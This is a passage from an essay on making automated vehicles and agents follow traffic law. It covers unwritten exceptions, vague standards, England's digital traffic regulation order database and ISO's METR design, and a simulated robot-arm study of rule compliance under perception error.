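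A model learned from cases usually cannot explain its answers. Prakken considers this less serious for an autonomous vehicle than for a judge, since the vehicle only has to behave lawfully and a log of its internal actions may be enough if a dispute reaches court. But the log might not show what the vehicle's software had learned to treat as reasonable, which an auditor would need to know to find the same error in other vehicles.

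### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

The techniques for vague terms rely on the coder knowing which term is causing trouble. When a rule has an unwritten exception, its literal reading can give the wrong answer even if every word is clear. Prakken's example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an American case in which a man killed his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance. The inheritance statute gave him a share, but the court refused his claim on the ground that nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing.

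Prakken explains why a coder cannot fix this by adding "unless the heir would profit from his own wrongdoing" to the rule. The program would not treat inheriting from a grandfather one has killed as profiting from wrongdoing unless someone had coded that too. Defeasible logic can handle an exception that someone has entered, but it cannot detect that a new one is needed.

Some unwritten exceptions are well known to lawyers. CRLP notes that in countries such as Britain, a statute that creates an offence does not usually mention general defences such as duress, or the rule that young children cannot commit offences. Jersey's drafters deliberately leave these out of their code, which represents only what the legislation explicitly states. A driverless vehicle that treated such code as complete could not take the missing defences into account.

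The more common problem in traffic is a rule that everyone expects drivers to break. *An Ontology-Based Approach to Relax Traffic Regulation for Autonomous Vehicle Assistance* (Morignot and Nashashibi, 2012) describes a car stuck behind a lorry that is unloading furniture. The lane has a solid line on one side and a pavement on the other. Under French law the car must wait, perhaps for a long time. A human driver would wait a while, check for oncoming traffic and cross the line, and few people would object.

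Morignot and Nashashibi coded this behaviour. In simplified form, their rule is:

```
IF   stopped_behind(a, b)
AND  emotion(a, Nervous)
AND  clear(opposite_lane)
THEN move(a, opposite_lane), although illegal
```

The car stays behind the lorry while its "driver emotion" is "Relaxed", and "Nervous" means that it has waited a reasonable time. Morignot and Nashashibi don't say how many minutes should pass before the car becomes "Nervous", which they consider a question for cognitive psychology. Their rule therefore writes down a previously unwritten exception but makes it depend on a vague term.

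A second rule lets the car pass by driving along the pavement. As printed, the rule does not require the pavement to be clear. The two researchers based the rules on the driving experience of people in their laboratory, who would all have checked for pedestrians without thinking about it, and conditions that obvious are easy to leave out of code.

A legislature can write the exception down instead. Rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code allows drivers to cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle, if this is necessary and the road is clear. The car behind the lorry would then have express permission. It would still have to judge whether crossing was "necessary", but its manufacturer would not have to decide when to break the law.

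Prakken concludes that an autonomous system should be "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed", because social convention and common sense sometimes override legal rules. He gives the example of a driver who slightly exceeds the speed limit in a queue of cars all doing the same. Rule-guided behaviour describes human driving accurately, but it is risky as a design principle because every vehicle in a fleet would repeat the same misjudged exception.

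### A "reasonable machine"

Courts often decide what a vague duty requires by asking what a reasonable person would have done. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) suggests that a world run by AI will eventually need a "reasonable machine" standard, perhaps with a separate version for each profession AI takes up. Wiles does not define the standard, but his main example shows why one might be useful.

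Fluffy is an imaginary robot guard dog whose contract is also its program. Fluffy must stop anyone who comes within 100 metres of the home at night, must stay within 200 metres of the home, and may use its taser. The distances are easy to code. When a person is 80 metres away at night, the program returns the obligation to "Stop" that person but, as Wiles acknowledges, it does not specify whether Fluffy should warn them, block their way or tackle them.

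The taser rule requires more interpretation than it seems to. The contract permits the taser's use unconditionally, but the coded rule permits it only if an unspecified condition is true. That condition would presumably reflect what a sensible guard would do, but neither the contract nor the code states it, so someone has to supply it.

It is not obvious whether the law should compare a machine with a person or with other machines. Consider a duty to keep a safe distance from the car in front. If both vehicles are travelling at speed v, and the van reacts after t seconds, it can avoid a collision when the car brakes hard if the gap is at least:

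`gap = v·t + v²/(2·a_van) − v²/(2·a_car)`

a_van and a_car are the rates at which the vehicles can brake. Suppose both are doing 30 mph (13.4 m/s), and the loaded van brakes at 5 m/s² and the car at 7. The van needs a gap of about 25 metres if its driver is a person who reacts in 1.5 seconds, but only about 12 if it is driven by a computer that reacts in half a second. A gap of 15 metres would therefore be unreasonable by the human standard and reasonable by the machine standard.

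Judging an automated van by what such vans can do fits the purpose of the duty better, but the driver in front sees only that the van is too close. A machine can also be less capable than a reasonable person, who understands a police officer's wave. It would be strange to excuse a van from understanding the wave because other vans cannot understand it either.

### How much law can be coded

Harry Surden holds that computers can model areas of law where officials rarely differ. He bases this on his variable determinacy thesis, the thesis that legal uncertainty is a matter of degree and varies from one area to another. On this view, scholars who emphasise hard cases are right about those cases but cannot infer that all law resists automation, and it makes little sense to ask whether law as a whole can be coded. *Indeterminacy of Legal Language as a Guide Towards Ideally Algorithmisable Areas*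 (Krištofík, 2024) likewise uses indeterminacy as a guide to which areas suit automation.

Critics of this view usually point out that even a settled rule can become contestable. The Texas driver challenged a rule that consisted of little more than the number two. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court held that a driver who unbuckled at a red light had done so "while driving". Surden's thesis allows for some uncertainty everywhere, so such disputes do not refute it, but they show that determinacy can change over time. A coder who classifies a provision as safe to automate therefore has to keep checking that it still is.

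Both sides of the debate over rules as code, including many supporters, tend to assume that it suits "prescriptive" provisions and fails for "discretionary" or "evaluative" ones. CRLP argues that this is true only if the purpose is to run the law without a human decision-maker. An unsupervised van has to apply the law in just that way, so CRLP's argument does not increase the share of law that the van can apply.

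*Closing the Loop* (2026) concerns AI systems whose legal reasoning a computer can formally verify. It suggests that even if a computer cannot determine whether a court balanced two rights correctly, it may be able to check that the court discussed every right affected and that each step of its reasoning follows from the last. A similar check on an agent could confirm, for example, that the van had considered the length of the queue, the size of the load and the free spaces nearby before it decided to stay in the bay. The check would show whether the van had ignored any of these factors, but not whether it had weighed them badly.

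### Writing laws that need less judgment

Legislators can remove some vague terms from the law, and Denmark has gone furthest in making this a general policy. In 2018 the parties in its parliament agreed that new legislation should be "digital-ready", and ministries now assess bills against seven principles. These include simple and clear rules, concepts that different authorities use in the same way, and support for automated case handling, which favours objective criteria over case-by-case assessment. The policy still allows discretion, but it gives a ministry that wants to keep it a reason to explain why. CRLP observes that the European Union's related idea of digital-ready policymaking ranges from avoiding problems in laws that a computer will run anyway to designing all policy for automatic execution as far as possible.

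Replacing vague terms with precise ones lets claimants predict the result, leads officials to treat similar people alike, and speeds up decisions. An agent can also follow an unobservable rule much more easily if the rule's terms match data that a register already holds.

Replacing a vague term with precise criteria harms people whose circumstances do not fit the criteria. Suppose the council replaces "reasonably necessary to unload" with a limit of 20 minutes. A courier who needs two minutes may now stay in the bay for another 18, while a removal firm that needs 35 minutes to unload a piano breaks the law. Universal credit had monthly assessment periods that a computer could easily apply, but Danielle Johnson lost money because of the date of her payday. Vague terms also let legislators provide for situations they cannot foresee. Sometimes vague terms make it possible for parties that disagree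 about the details to pass a law, because the courts can settle those details later.

The council could keep the standard but state in its order that any stay of up to ten minutes counts as reasonably necessary, and that longer stays depend on the circumstances. The van could then follow the order by leaving within ten minutes, without judging whether its stay was necessary. The removal firm could still stay for 35 minutes and defend its decision if challenged. The van would give up some longer stays that a court might have allowed, but the council would set the threshold publicly instead of leaving each manufacturer to pick its own.

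## Delivering the current rule to the agent

A clearer order only helps a van that has received it. If the council replaces the permit rule with a ten-minute allowance on Monday, a van that still holds last week's data will drive past the bay on Tuesday even though it could now stop there. The van also has to identify which rules apply to its type of vehicle at that place and time.

Each developer of automated vehicles currently has to compile those rules separately. ISO's draft *Management of Electronic Surface Transport Regulations (METR) Vision* (2021) notes that most countries have thousands of jurisdictions and that their rules differ unpredictably. Pennsylvania lets delivery robots travel on pavements at up to 12 mph, and Florida at up to 15. Pennsylvania accepts robots weighing 550 pounds, while Washington state's limit is 120. METR is meant to let the public bodies that make these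 rules, or someone acting for them, publish each rule once for everyone.

### How METR passes on a rule

The design divides the work into four roles:

1. The regulator makes the rule. For the loading bay this is the council, and METR plays no part in its decision.
2. The translator puts the rule into a form that machines can interpret.
3. The disseminator makes the translated rule available, either on request or by subscription.
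4. The end user receives it. This can be a car, a delivery robot, a lorry driver's display or a pedestrian's phone.

One organisation can fill several roles. For example, a council might translate its own orders. Several regulators usually have authority over the same spot. A national speed limit may apply on a street where the city sets the low-emission zone and the council controls the loading bay. *Digital twin use cases* (Soni, Reshad and Kotilainen, 2025), a report for Europe's national road directors, therefore describes a further role, the collector, who gathers the rules from all the translators and gives the disseminator one combined set.

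ISO calls authenticity "the critical point", because a vehicle should not act on a rule unless it can check where the rule came from. The usual tool is a digital signature, which the translator's computer produces by combining the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can test the signature. A certificate from a trusted body, valid for a set period, confirms that the public key belongs to the council. If somebody changes "11:00" to "10:00" in transit, the test fails. The disseminator can run this test before passing the record on, and the van or its operator can run it again on receipt.

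A valid signature proves who issued the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the translator understood the order. If a clerk types "10:00" by mistake and then signs the record, the signature is still valid. ISO's draft therefore requires a way for the regulator to audit the stored version against the law.

Some councils may never publish their rules, so the draft also allows intermediaries to learn the rules and publish them by proxy. The signature then traces back to, say, a mapping company rather than the council. This is better than having no published rules, but the van's operator has to decide how far to trust a company that may have copied the hours from a sign.

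In one of ISO's scenarios, a lorry that can drive itself on motorways requests the rules for several possible routes when it receives its load. It stores them and afterwards requests only rules that it lacks or whose certificate will expire before the trip ends. If the human driver leaves the expected route, the lorry sends another request. Storing the rules reduces the number of messages and ensures that the lorry still has the rules when it loses its signal.

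ISO hoped to finish the METR specifications by the end of 2024. The programme for a transport congress in Istanbul, key4events' *SIS 28 Delivering digital traffic regulation orders in Europe* (2026), still described technical specifications as something ISO and its European counterpart would develop. For now, national services can borrow from METR's design, but a van cannot connect to METR itself.

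### What an English record contains

England has a working service that provides traffic rules as data. A council that wants to restrict parking, lower a speed limit or close a street makes a traffic regulation order, usually on paper. A digital traffic regulation order, or D-TRO, is a structured record of one. Councils or their software suppliers send these records to a central database run by the Department for Transport, which anyone can register to use for free. The database has no map or search page, so companies write their own software to fetch the data.

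Each record describes one or more "provisions", the places where they apply, and the conditions on them, such as times and types of vehicle. For the original loading-bay order, a record might look like this in simplified form:

```
event:       permanent order made
provision:   loading bay, permit holders only
place:       polygon in British National Grid coordinates
times:       Monday to Friday, 07:00 to 11:00
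applies to:  all vehicles without a permit
```

This is machine-readable law but not machine-executable law, so the manufacturer still has to write the rule itself.

The data model, which defines the fields and the values they can take, leaves some things out on purpose. According to the Department for Transport's *TRO-Modelling Key Concepts*, existing orders vary so much that trying to model all of them would be impractical, and the aim is to capture the full meaning of "a large majority". Several of the department's choices affect a vehicle that relies on the data:

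- A council may draw the same restriction as a polygon or as a line. The department prefers polygons but does not insist on them. If the bay is only a line along the kerb, the software has to assume how far into the road it extends, which matters to a van that is double-parked two metres out.
- Councils can add their own values to some of the lists when none of the standard ones fits. A van that meets an unfamiliar value has found a restriction it cannot read, and it would be a mistake to skip the record as if it were empty.
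- The database does not accept scans of orders or their maps, so an operator who doubts a record has to look for the order somewhere else.
- The department does not expect to keep every old record, so in two years' time an operator's own copy may be the only evidence of what the data said on a given morning.

The Department for Transport's *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* also warns that the data model may contain errors and can change without notice. If a new version renames a field, a program written for the old one could fail to find the loading hours and report that no restriction applies. Software that reads the records should check which version it has received and stop with an error if it does not recognise that version.

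### Publication is not yet compulsory

Section 93 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets ministers require councils to publish this information. It covers permanent, experimental and temporary orders, closures for special events and speed-limit orders. Ministers may use the power only if they consider that publication will help communicate the effects of the orders to automated vehicles, or to electronic equipment that helps people drive. Their regulations must specify who receives the information, when and in what form. The regulations can refer to a data standard "as it exists from time to time", so the department can revise the standard without returning to Parliament. They can also cover orders made before the act.

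The section came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. But under the section ministers "may" make regulations, and until they do, no council has to publish anything under it. AppyWay, which sells software for these records, wrongly tells councils in *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* that the act "already makes" digital data a legal requirement, though the same page later explains that the regulations are still to come. As of 29 September 2026, AppyWay expected the regulations to go before Parliament soon and to give councils about 12 weeks to comply. The government had just confirmed a payment of £37,000 to each highway authority in England towards the cost.

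The date has moved before. HAUC(UK)'s *Consultation on draft regulations for digital traffic orders* announced a draft in January 2025. An industry coalition, quoted in TransportXtra's *Open letter calls for certainty on D-TROs*, later complained that the deadline had slipped from July 2025 to October and then towards 2026. Causeway, whose software produces many of the records, thought in mid-2026 that the regulations might not appear until spring 2027.

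Meanwhile, many councils publish voluntarily. By Causeway's count, the database held around 130,000 orders from 200 authorities in mid-2026 and had more than 250 registered data users. Nobody has published the total number of orders in force, so the coverage rate can't be calculated, but the available figures suggest it is low. The database had been running for well over a year by then, and Causeway estimates that English authorities make hundreds of thousands of orders every year, mostly temporary ones for roadworks. Sweden, with less than a fifth of England's population, has about 240,000 orders in its national collection, according to Soni and colleagues.

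The regulations will not close the gap quickly. Causeway expects them to cover only new and amended orders at first. If the council made the loading-bay order in 1998 and has not amended it since, the order could stay out of the database for years.

### When the order, the sign and the record differ

The Department for Transport's *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025) states that a D-TRO record is "not a legal document, but rather a digital extract of the legal order". The signed or sealed order held by the council remains the law, and only that order creates the restriction. The digital record and the sign at the kerb are two further versions of the same restriction.

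Suppose a van without a permit reaches the bay at half past ten on a Tuesday and follows the record:

| Order | Sign | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 11 | 7 to 11 | 7 to 10 | The van stops unlawfully, and the sign would have warned a driver |
| 7 to 11 | 7 to 10 | 7 to 11 | The van drives on, while a driver who relied on the sign would have a good defence |
| 7 to 10 | 7 to 11 | 7 to 10 | The van stops lawfully but may get a ticket and have to appeal |
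| Revoked | 7 to 11 | 7 to 11 | The van drives on, although anyone may use the bay |

The first row is the worst for the operator. Section 93 contains no defence for a vehicle that relied on an incorrect record. Under Part 1 of the act, which was not yet in force in June 2026, a vehicle drives itself "legally" if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. One incorrect record would be unlikely to make the whole fleet's risk unacceptable. But the minister may vary, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation because of a single infraction, and the act does not exempt infractions caused by official data. The minister can also demand information to establish "whether, how or why" a vehicle committed an infraction. An operator who saved the record could at least show why, and a sensible regulator would then raise the error with the council.

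A cautious van could obey the stricter of the sign and the record. This works well enough at a loading bay, where the van may miss some lawful stops but can park elsewhere. It works less well for speed limits. If an old 30 mph sign is still standing on a road where the limit is now 50, a van that obeys the sign will obstruct traffic. And when the sign and the record give opposite directions for a one-way street, neither is stricter, so the van needs to avoid the street or ask someone.

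The operator can also report the conflict. In another of ISO's scenarios, a delivery robot finds a box blocking the pavement, its company notifies the national rule database, and the database's staff confirm the obstruction before warning other users. Vans that pass thousands of signs a day could report mismatches in the same way, giving councils a low-cost check on both their signs and their data. Confirmation matters because a camera that misread a dirty sign would otherwise corrupt a correct record.

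Soni and colleagues expect physical signs to remain necessary for the foreseeable future, because people will keep driving alongside automated vehicles and the digital maps are incomplete. As long as drivers depend on signs, councils will have to maintain both the signs and the record, even though it might seem simpler to remove the signs and make the record the law.

### Digital traffic rules elsewhere

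European Union rules on real-time traffic information already class traffic regulations as a "crucial" type of data. Countries share the data they have through national access points, often in DATEX II, a common European format, but what they have varies a great deal. Swedish authorities must deliver their orders as PDF files to a central collection, which people can read but vehicles mostly cannot use. Norway and the Netherlands have been building their own services. The lex2vehicle project is studying how legislators should write traffic rules so that automated vehicles can follow them.

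Soni and colleagues asked road authorities which rules they most wanted to digitise. The top priorities were speed limits, road markings, one-way streets and other restrictions on direction, and rules that change during the day. Parking and loading were not on the list. Only five organisations attended a workshop and seven answered a questionnaire, and most were national authorities that run main roads. The results still suggest that authorities may digitise kerb rules later, although delivery vans need the most help at the kerb.

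The United States has no national counterpart to the English database. Most publishing there is voluntary and covers one subject at a time. The Work Zone Data Exchange is a common format for roadworks, and the Curb Data Specification is one for loading and parking. Soni and colleagues also describe a method Matthew Huffman built for breaking the California Vehicle Code into database entries. Each entry records whom a rule applies to, its exceptions and how vague it is. Such entries would cover the general rules that no council order contains, but they come from a researcher rather than the legislature.

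### Drone zones and DJI's change of policy

Airspace rules are easier to put into a database than the rules for a high street. A drone zone is a shape on the map with a floor, a ceiling, a period of validity and a list of conditions, and there is no physical sign that could contradict the data. Since 2021, EU law has required member states that create such zones to publish them in a common digital format. The geo-awareness systems described earlier use this data to alert the pilot.

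An alert is a weaker response than a refusal to fly. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, used to prevent its aircraft from taking off in or entering certain zones, such as those around major airports, unless the company unlocked the zone for the pilot. It ended this in the United States in January 2025, when it replaced its own zone data with the aviation regulator's and turned the no-fly zones into "enhanced warning zones", where the pilot sees an alert and can carry on. DJI had made a similar change in much of Europe a year earlier. It argued that the operator should decide because the operator is ultimately responsible under the law. Brendan Schulman, who once led DJI's policy work, replied that automatic limits had contributed a good deal to aviation safety.

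DJI switched from its own map to official data, and from blocking flights to warning pilots. Official data is the better guide to the law, because a manufacturer's map may forbid flights that the regulator allows, and an emergency crew then has to ask a company for permission to do its job. Whether to warn or block depends on how often the data is wrong and how pilots behave. Blocking stops authorised pilots as well as careless ones, while warnings let authorised pilots fly but rely on everyone else to read them. An autonomous drone has no pilot to warn, so its developer has to decide beforehand how it should respond to an alert.

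Under either policy, if a zone is missing from the data, the aircraft neither blocks the flight nor warns the pilot, who may take the lack of a warning as permission.

### Why an empty result does not mean permission

The van, too, may query the database about a street and receive no records. The street may have no restriction, or it may have one that nobody has published.

As an illustration, suppose that 30% of streets have a restriction and that councils have published 80% of those restrictions. These numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 streets, 300 have a restriction. The database contains 240 of them and lacks 60. The other 700 streets have none. The van therefore gets an empty result on 760 streets, and 60 of those are restricted:

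`P(restricted | no record) = (0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70) = 0.06 / 0.76 ≈ 8%`

A van that stops on 20 such streets a day would stop on one or two restricted ones on average. Not every such stop would be unlawful, since the restriction may apply at another hour. The result depends heavily on both numbers:

| Streets with a restriction | Restrictions published | Chance of a restriction after an empty result |
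|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 2% |
| 30% | 80% | 8% |
| 30% | 40% | 20% |
| 70% | 80% | 32% |

The last row resembles a city centre, where almost every kerb has some rule. An empty result there is more likely to be a gap in the data than one on a quiet estate, even though the councils have published the same share of their orders. National coverage figures would not show this difference. If the first regulations apply only to new and amended orders, the missing restrictions will be mostly old ones, and a street whose restrictions have not changed for 20 years will appear to have none.

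The van's camera can help by looking for signs. If nine in ten restrictions have a legible sign, and signs go missing independently of records, then finding no sign on a street with no record lowers the chance of a restriction there from 8% to just under 1%. The independence assumption is optimistic, because a council that is late updating its records may well be late maintaining its signs.

Some rules will never have a record, because no order created them. The orders listed in section 93 do not include the default 30 mph limit on lit English streets or the general duty not to obstruct the road. Even a complete database of orders would return no speed limit for a street where only the default applies, and a van programmed to treat the missing record as "no limit" would be wrong. The manufacturer has to load such defaults separately.

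Treating an empty result as permission is the same mistake as in the foundling case, but with the opposite effect. The inference is sound only if the database is known to be complete for that street. Councils could make it sound by publishing, alongside the orders, a list of the streets for which they have entered every order, with the date of the last check. The service could then give one of three answers: a restriction applies, the council has confirmed that there is none, or it is unknown whether one applies. Distinguishing the last two would help the operator of a delivery van more than another few thousand records would, because the operator would know when to send someone to look.

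### Late, withdrawn and forged records

The van's copy of a complete database can still be out of date. If the van downloads its data at six in the morning and again at noon, and the council publishes a restriction at seven that takes effect immediately, the van is without it for five hours. When the council knows of the change beforehand, it can prevent this by publishing the restriction early with a start date, and the English service is expected to hold future orders for this reason. Its data model has a separate entry for each stage of a temporary order, from the notice of intention to the making, extension or revocation.

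A temporary order may authorise a street closure for three weeks when the workers need the road for only two days. A van that relies only on the record of the order will avoid an open street for most of the three weeks. The department therefore reports the actual start and end of such closures through a separate mechanism, and a vehicle needs both the order and these reports.

Emergency rules cannot be announced early. ISO gives the example of a town that bans automated driving wherever snow is falling. An official watches the weather radar and street cameras and marks the affected roads, and the change goes out to every automated vehicle in the area. A car with a person on board finds a safe place to hand over control. A car that has lost its connection does not receive the ban and keeps driving in the snow.

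When the council revokes an order, the van has to delete its stored copy, or it will go on obeying a rule that no longer exists. It should delete the copy only when it receives a notice of revocation. An expired certificate means only that the van can no longer be sure the record is current. If the software also deletes records whose certificates have expired, the van can lose restrictions that are still in force.

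Someone who wants a quiet street could forge a closure, and a haulage firm could remove a weight limit. Signatures make both difficult, but an attacker who can intercept the van's connection could still hold back a record or send last year's version, which carries a genuine signature. To detect this, the van needs a signed index that lists every current record for the area with its version number and the time of issue. If the index lists 41 records and only 40 arrive, one is missing. If the index is two days old, the van should not rely on it for anything that could have changed since.

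Loss of connection is far more common than an attack, and the two can look alike from inside the van. Soni and colleagues report that METR will need local broadcasts as well as internet servers, so that a transmitter near roadworks can reach passing vehicles during an outage. Without such a broadcast, the van has only its stored rules. These are adequate for the loading bay, whose hours change perhaps once in ten years, but not for a lane that a control room opens and closes with the traffic. Each record could include a limit on how long a vehicle may rely on it without a fresh check, perhaps a month for the bay and a minute for the lane. After that, the van would treat the rule as unknown, and its operator would need to have decided in advance what it should do in that case.

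## Matching rules to facts and turning them into limits on action

Even with a correct, current copy of the loading-bay order, the van's software must still ground the rule, for instance by establishing that the kerb beside the van is the bay in the record. It must then turn the verdict "must not stand here" into a limit on where the van goes.

Waymo's robotaxis have had trouble with grounding even where the rule is familiar and the fact is in plain view. In Texas, a driver may not pass a school bus that has stopped to load or unload children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that did so in Austin just before 8 a.m. on 12 January. The company had recalled its vehicles a month earlier, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes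 since the start of the school year. In one January incident, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), the car stopped for the bus, but other vehicles then drove past. The car prompted a remote worker to say whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The worker wrongly answered no, so the software applied the right rule to a false fact and the car passed the bus.

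*Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that violations continued after the recall and a software update. In November the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). As with Waymo's parking tickets, a count of violations alone doesn't give an error rate, but in a simulation researchers can count the successes too.

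### A robot arm and a forbidden square

Waldner and colleagues measured both steps with a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid. The rules forbid the centre cell. Each episode starts the cube in an outer cell and sets the goal in the opposite one, so the shortest route always crosses the forbidden cell. Each version of the agent ran 400 episodes, with 50 variations for each of eight pairs of cells.

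The arm's software does not receive the cube's coordinates. It has to estimate them from a camera image, and it goes through these steps before every push:

1. A world model, which is a neural network that has learned how the scene changes when the arm moves, converts the image and the arm's joint readings into a long list of numbers. It then predicts how a possible push would change that list.
2. Probes, small models trained for this purpose, translate the numbers into facts that the rules mention, such as the cube's position.
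3. A rule program in defeasible deontic logic works out which obligations and permissions follow from those facts.
4. The planner builds a tree of possible pushes, up to three in a row. It prunes (removes) every push that would put the cube in an illegal position, according to the probes.
5. The arm carries out the first push of a remaining plan that reaches the goal. If no plan reaches it, the arm follows the one that ends closest.

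The arm did not need the centre cell to be marked, and the paper does not state whether that cell looked different from the others. The prohibition was in the rule program, and the planner compared the cube's estimated coordinates with the cell's fixed coordinates. The van would use the record of the loading bay in the same way when the sign is missing.

The cube is sometimes allowed in the centre. When the sign is yellow, the arm must first take the cube to a checkpoint cell. If the cube has not yet crossed the centre, the sign then turns green, which allows the cube to enter it. If the cube has already crossed the centre, the sign turns red and the arm must stop.

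### Errors about where the cube is

The law-constrained agent complied in 64.7% of its episodes. An agent with the same planner, but without pruning by legal rules, complied about a sixth as often. When the researchers gave the law-constrained agent the cube's true position instead of the probes' estimates, compliance rose to 93%. Imperfect perception therefore accounts for about 28 of the 35 percentage points by which the agent fell short of full compliance. Waldner and colleagues attribute the rest to the limits of the simulated environment.

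The median error in the estimates was 1.9 cm and the mean was 3.1 cm, both well under the 13.3 cm width of a grid cell. But the cube is 9 cm wide, so even when centered in its cell it is only about 2.2 cm from the next one. With an ordinary error, a plan that looks legal can therefore result in a breach. One error in ten was larger than 6.7 cm, and one in a hundred was larger than 19 cm, which is more than the width of a cell.

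Compliance rose from 64.7% to 88.7% when the planner added a safety margin by treating the cube as if it extended 4 cm further than it does. The arm also reached its goal more often, because fewer illegal crossings turned the sign red and stopped it. However, a 4 cm margin cannot compensate for a 19 cm error, and a margin would usually restrict a van more than it restricted the arm. A van 5.5 metres long fits into a lawful space of 6 metres with 25 cm to spare at each end, so it would have to drive on if its software required 30 cm.

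Perception errors also led the rule program to impose duties that did not apply. Under one of the rules, an arm whose cube is unlawfully in the centre must move it to the nearest legal cell. The program imposed this repair duty on the law-constrained agent 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre. The compliance rate does not reflect these errors, because moving a cube unnecessarily in this way breaks no rule. A van with the same fault might be standing lawfully just behind the bay, register its position as inside, and drive off while the courier was at a customer's door.

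This suggests using separate tests for entering and leaving. A wide margin makes sense for choosing where the van stops, but using the same margin to trigger the duty to leave would produce more false alarms.

### Four readings of one prohibition

"The cube must not be in the centre cell" sounds precise enough to need no interpretation. To enforce it, however, the researchers had to decide whether the cube is in the cell when its centre is, or when any part of it is. They also had to decide whether the rule applies only when the cube is at rest between pushes or throughout its path. They scored the same episodes under all four combinations:

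| When the cube breaks the rule | No legal constraint | Penalty for violations | Law-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its centre is in the cell at rest | 35.2% | 68.0% | 97.8% |
| Its centre enters the cell at any point | 13.8% | 55.7% | 94.8% |
| Any part of it is in the cell at rest | 13.0% | 49.7% | 83.3% |
| Any part of it enters the cell at any point | 11.3% | 44.8% | 65.5% |

The percentages measure compliance with this one prohibition, so the last figure is 65.5% rather than the 64.7% for the full set of rules. The law-constrained agent looks unreliable under the strictest reading and nearly perfect under the most lenient, although the cube moved in the same way. In about 71 of the 400 episodes, the cube partly entered the forbidden cell during a push but was completely outside it at rest.

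Waldner and colleagues rescored the same episodes under each reading instead of rerunning them. A planner that enforced only the most lenient reading would probably have pushed the cube closer to the cell, so 97.8% is not an estimate of how such an agent would perform.

The loading bay raises the same questions. The order forbids standing in the bay, but the van's rear doors may overhang the line by 20 cm, or one wheel may rest on it. The manufacturer has to choose one test for the whole fleet. Waldner and colleagues recommend that each rule come with the measurement its drafters intended. The council could state that a vehicle stands in the bay if it is stationary with any wheel inside the line.

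The simulation was easier than a street because the cube could not rotate, the grid stayed in one place, and nothing else moved. The sign also changed colour according to the cube's true position, which assumes a checkpoint that never makes mistakes. Speed is also an obstacle. The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, but the planner needed 12.5 seconds for each push, in which time a van at 30 mph would travel about 170 metres. The task was harder than most deliveries in one respect, because the shortest route was always forbidden.

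### Blocking, pricing and ranking violations

An agent can also turn a verdict into a limit by penalising illegal steps instead of pruning them. The agent in the middle column of the table may take an illegal step, but each one adds a 6.7 cm penalty to the plan. It therefore crosses the forbidden cell whenever doing so brings the cube more than 6.7 cm closer to the goal. This agent reached its goal in 95.8% of episodes, compared with 66.2% for the agent that pruned, but it broke the centre-cell rule more often than not. Choosing the size of the penalty is a legal decision, and no statute specifies what it should be.

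Pruning is difficult when every available plan breaks some rule. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car behind a broken-down vehicle. If the car stays in its lane, it cannot make progress, and if it passes, it breaks the rule on staying in lane. The paper's planner ranks the rules and compares plans lexicographically, which means it chooses the plan that violates the highest-ranked rule least and considers lower-ranked rules only to break ties.

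Suppose the ranking is collision risk, then leaving the lane, then delay, and that each violation has a score from 0 to 99:

| | Collision risk | Leaving the lane | Delay | Ranked score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | 3 | 10 | 00 03 10 | 8 |
| Plan B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 01 00 00 | 5 |

The lower score is better. With weights of 5, 1 and 0.5, Plan B wins, because the small amounts of lane-crossing and delay in Plan A outweigh Plan B's extra collision risk. Under the ranking, Plan A wins however long the delay. The ranked score is a small example of how Halder and colleagues make the comparison fast. They round each violation to a limited number of steps and give each rule its own block of binary digits in a single number. Violations of a lower-ranked rule can then never outweigh a violation of a higher-ranked one, and the planner has only one number to minimise.

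A strict ranking forces an answer to questions that the law leaves open, such as whether damage to property is worse than harm to an animal. The rulebook approach allows a designer to leave such a pair unranked. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, extends it to plans whose outcome is uncertain. Each rule has a function r that measures the size of a violation, a risk measure ρ that summarises the possible sizes, and a tolerance γ. The planner counts only the excess:

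`risk violation = max(ρ(r) − γ, 0)`

The choice of risk measure can decide whether a plan counts as lawful. Suppose the van estimates that a stop has a 90% chance of leaving it clear of the bay and a 10% chance of leaving it half a metre inside, and the tolerance is 10 cm:

| Risk measure | Value | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap | 5 cm | Yes |
| Overlap that the van stays within 90% of the time | 0 cm | Yes |
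| Average overlap in the worst 10% of cases | 50 cm | No |
| Worst case | 50 cm | No |

For a loading bay, the average seems a fair choice, since an overlap of half a metre once in ten stops does little harm. For a collision, the average would hide the outcome that matters. Wongpiromsarn's formula allows a different measure for each rule, but the manufacturer still has to choose them, and a regulator may reasonably want to know which ones it chose.

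### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Work on real road rules runs into the same two steps. Many researchers, like Yu and colleagues, write the rules in temporal logic. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, did this for German dual carriageways. Each of their rules has the form `□(premise → conclusion)`, where □ means "at every moment". Exceptions go into the premise as conditions that must be absent. The duty not to speed up while another vehicle overtakes becomes, in simplified notation:

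`□(other_vehicle_on_left AND near → NOT accelerating)`

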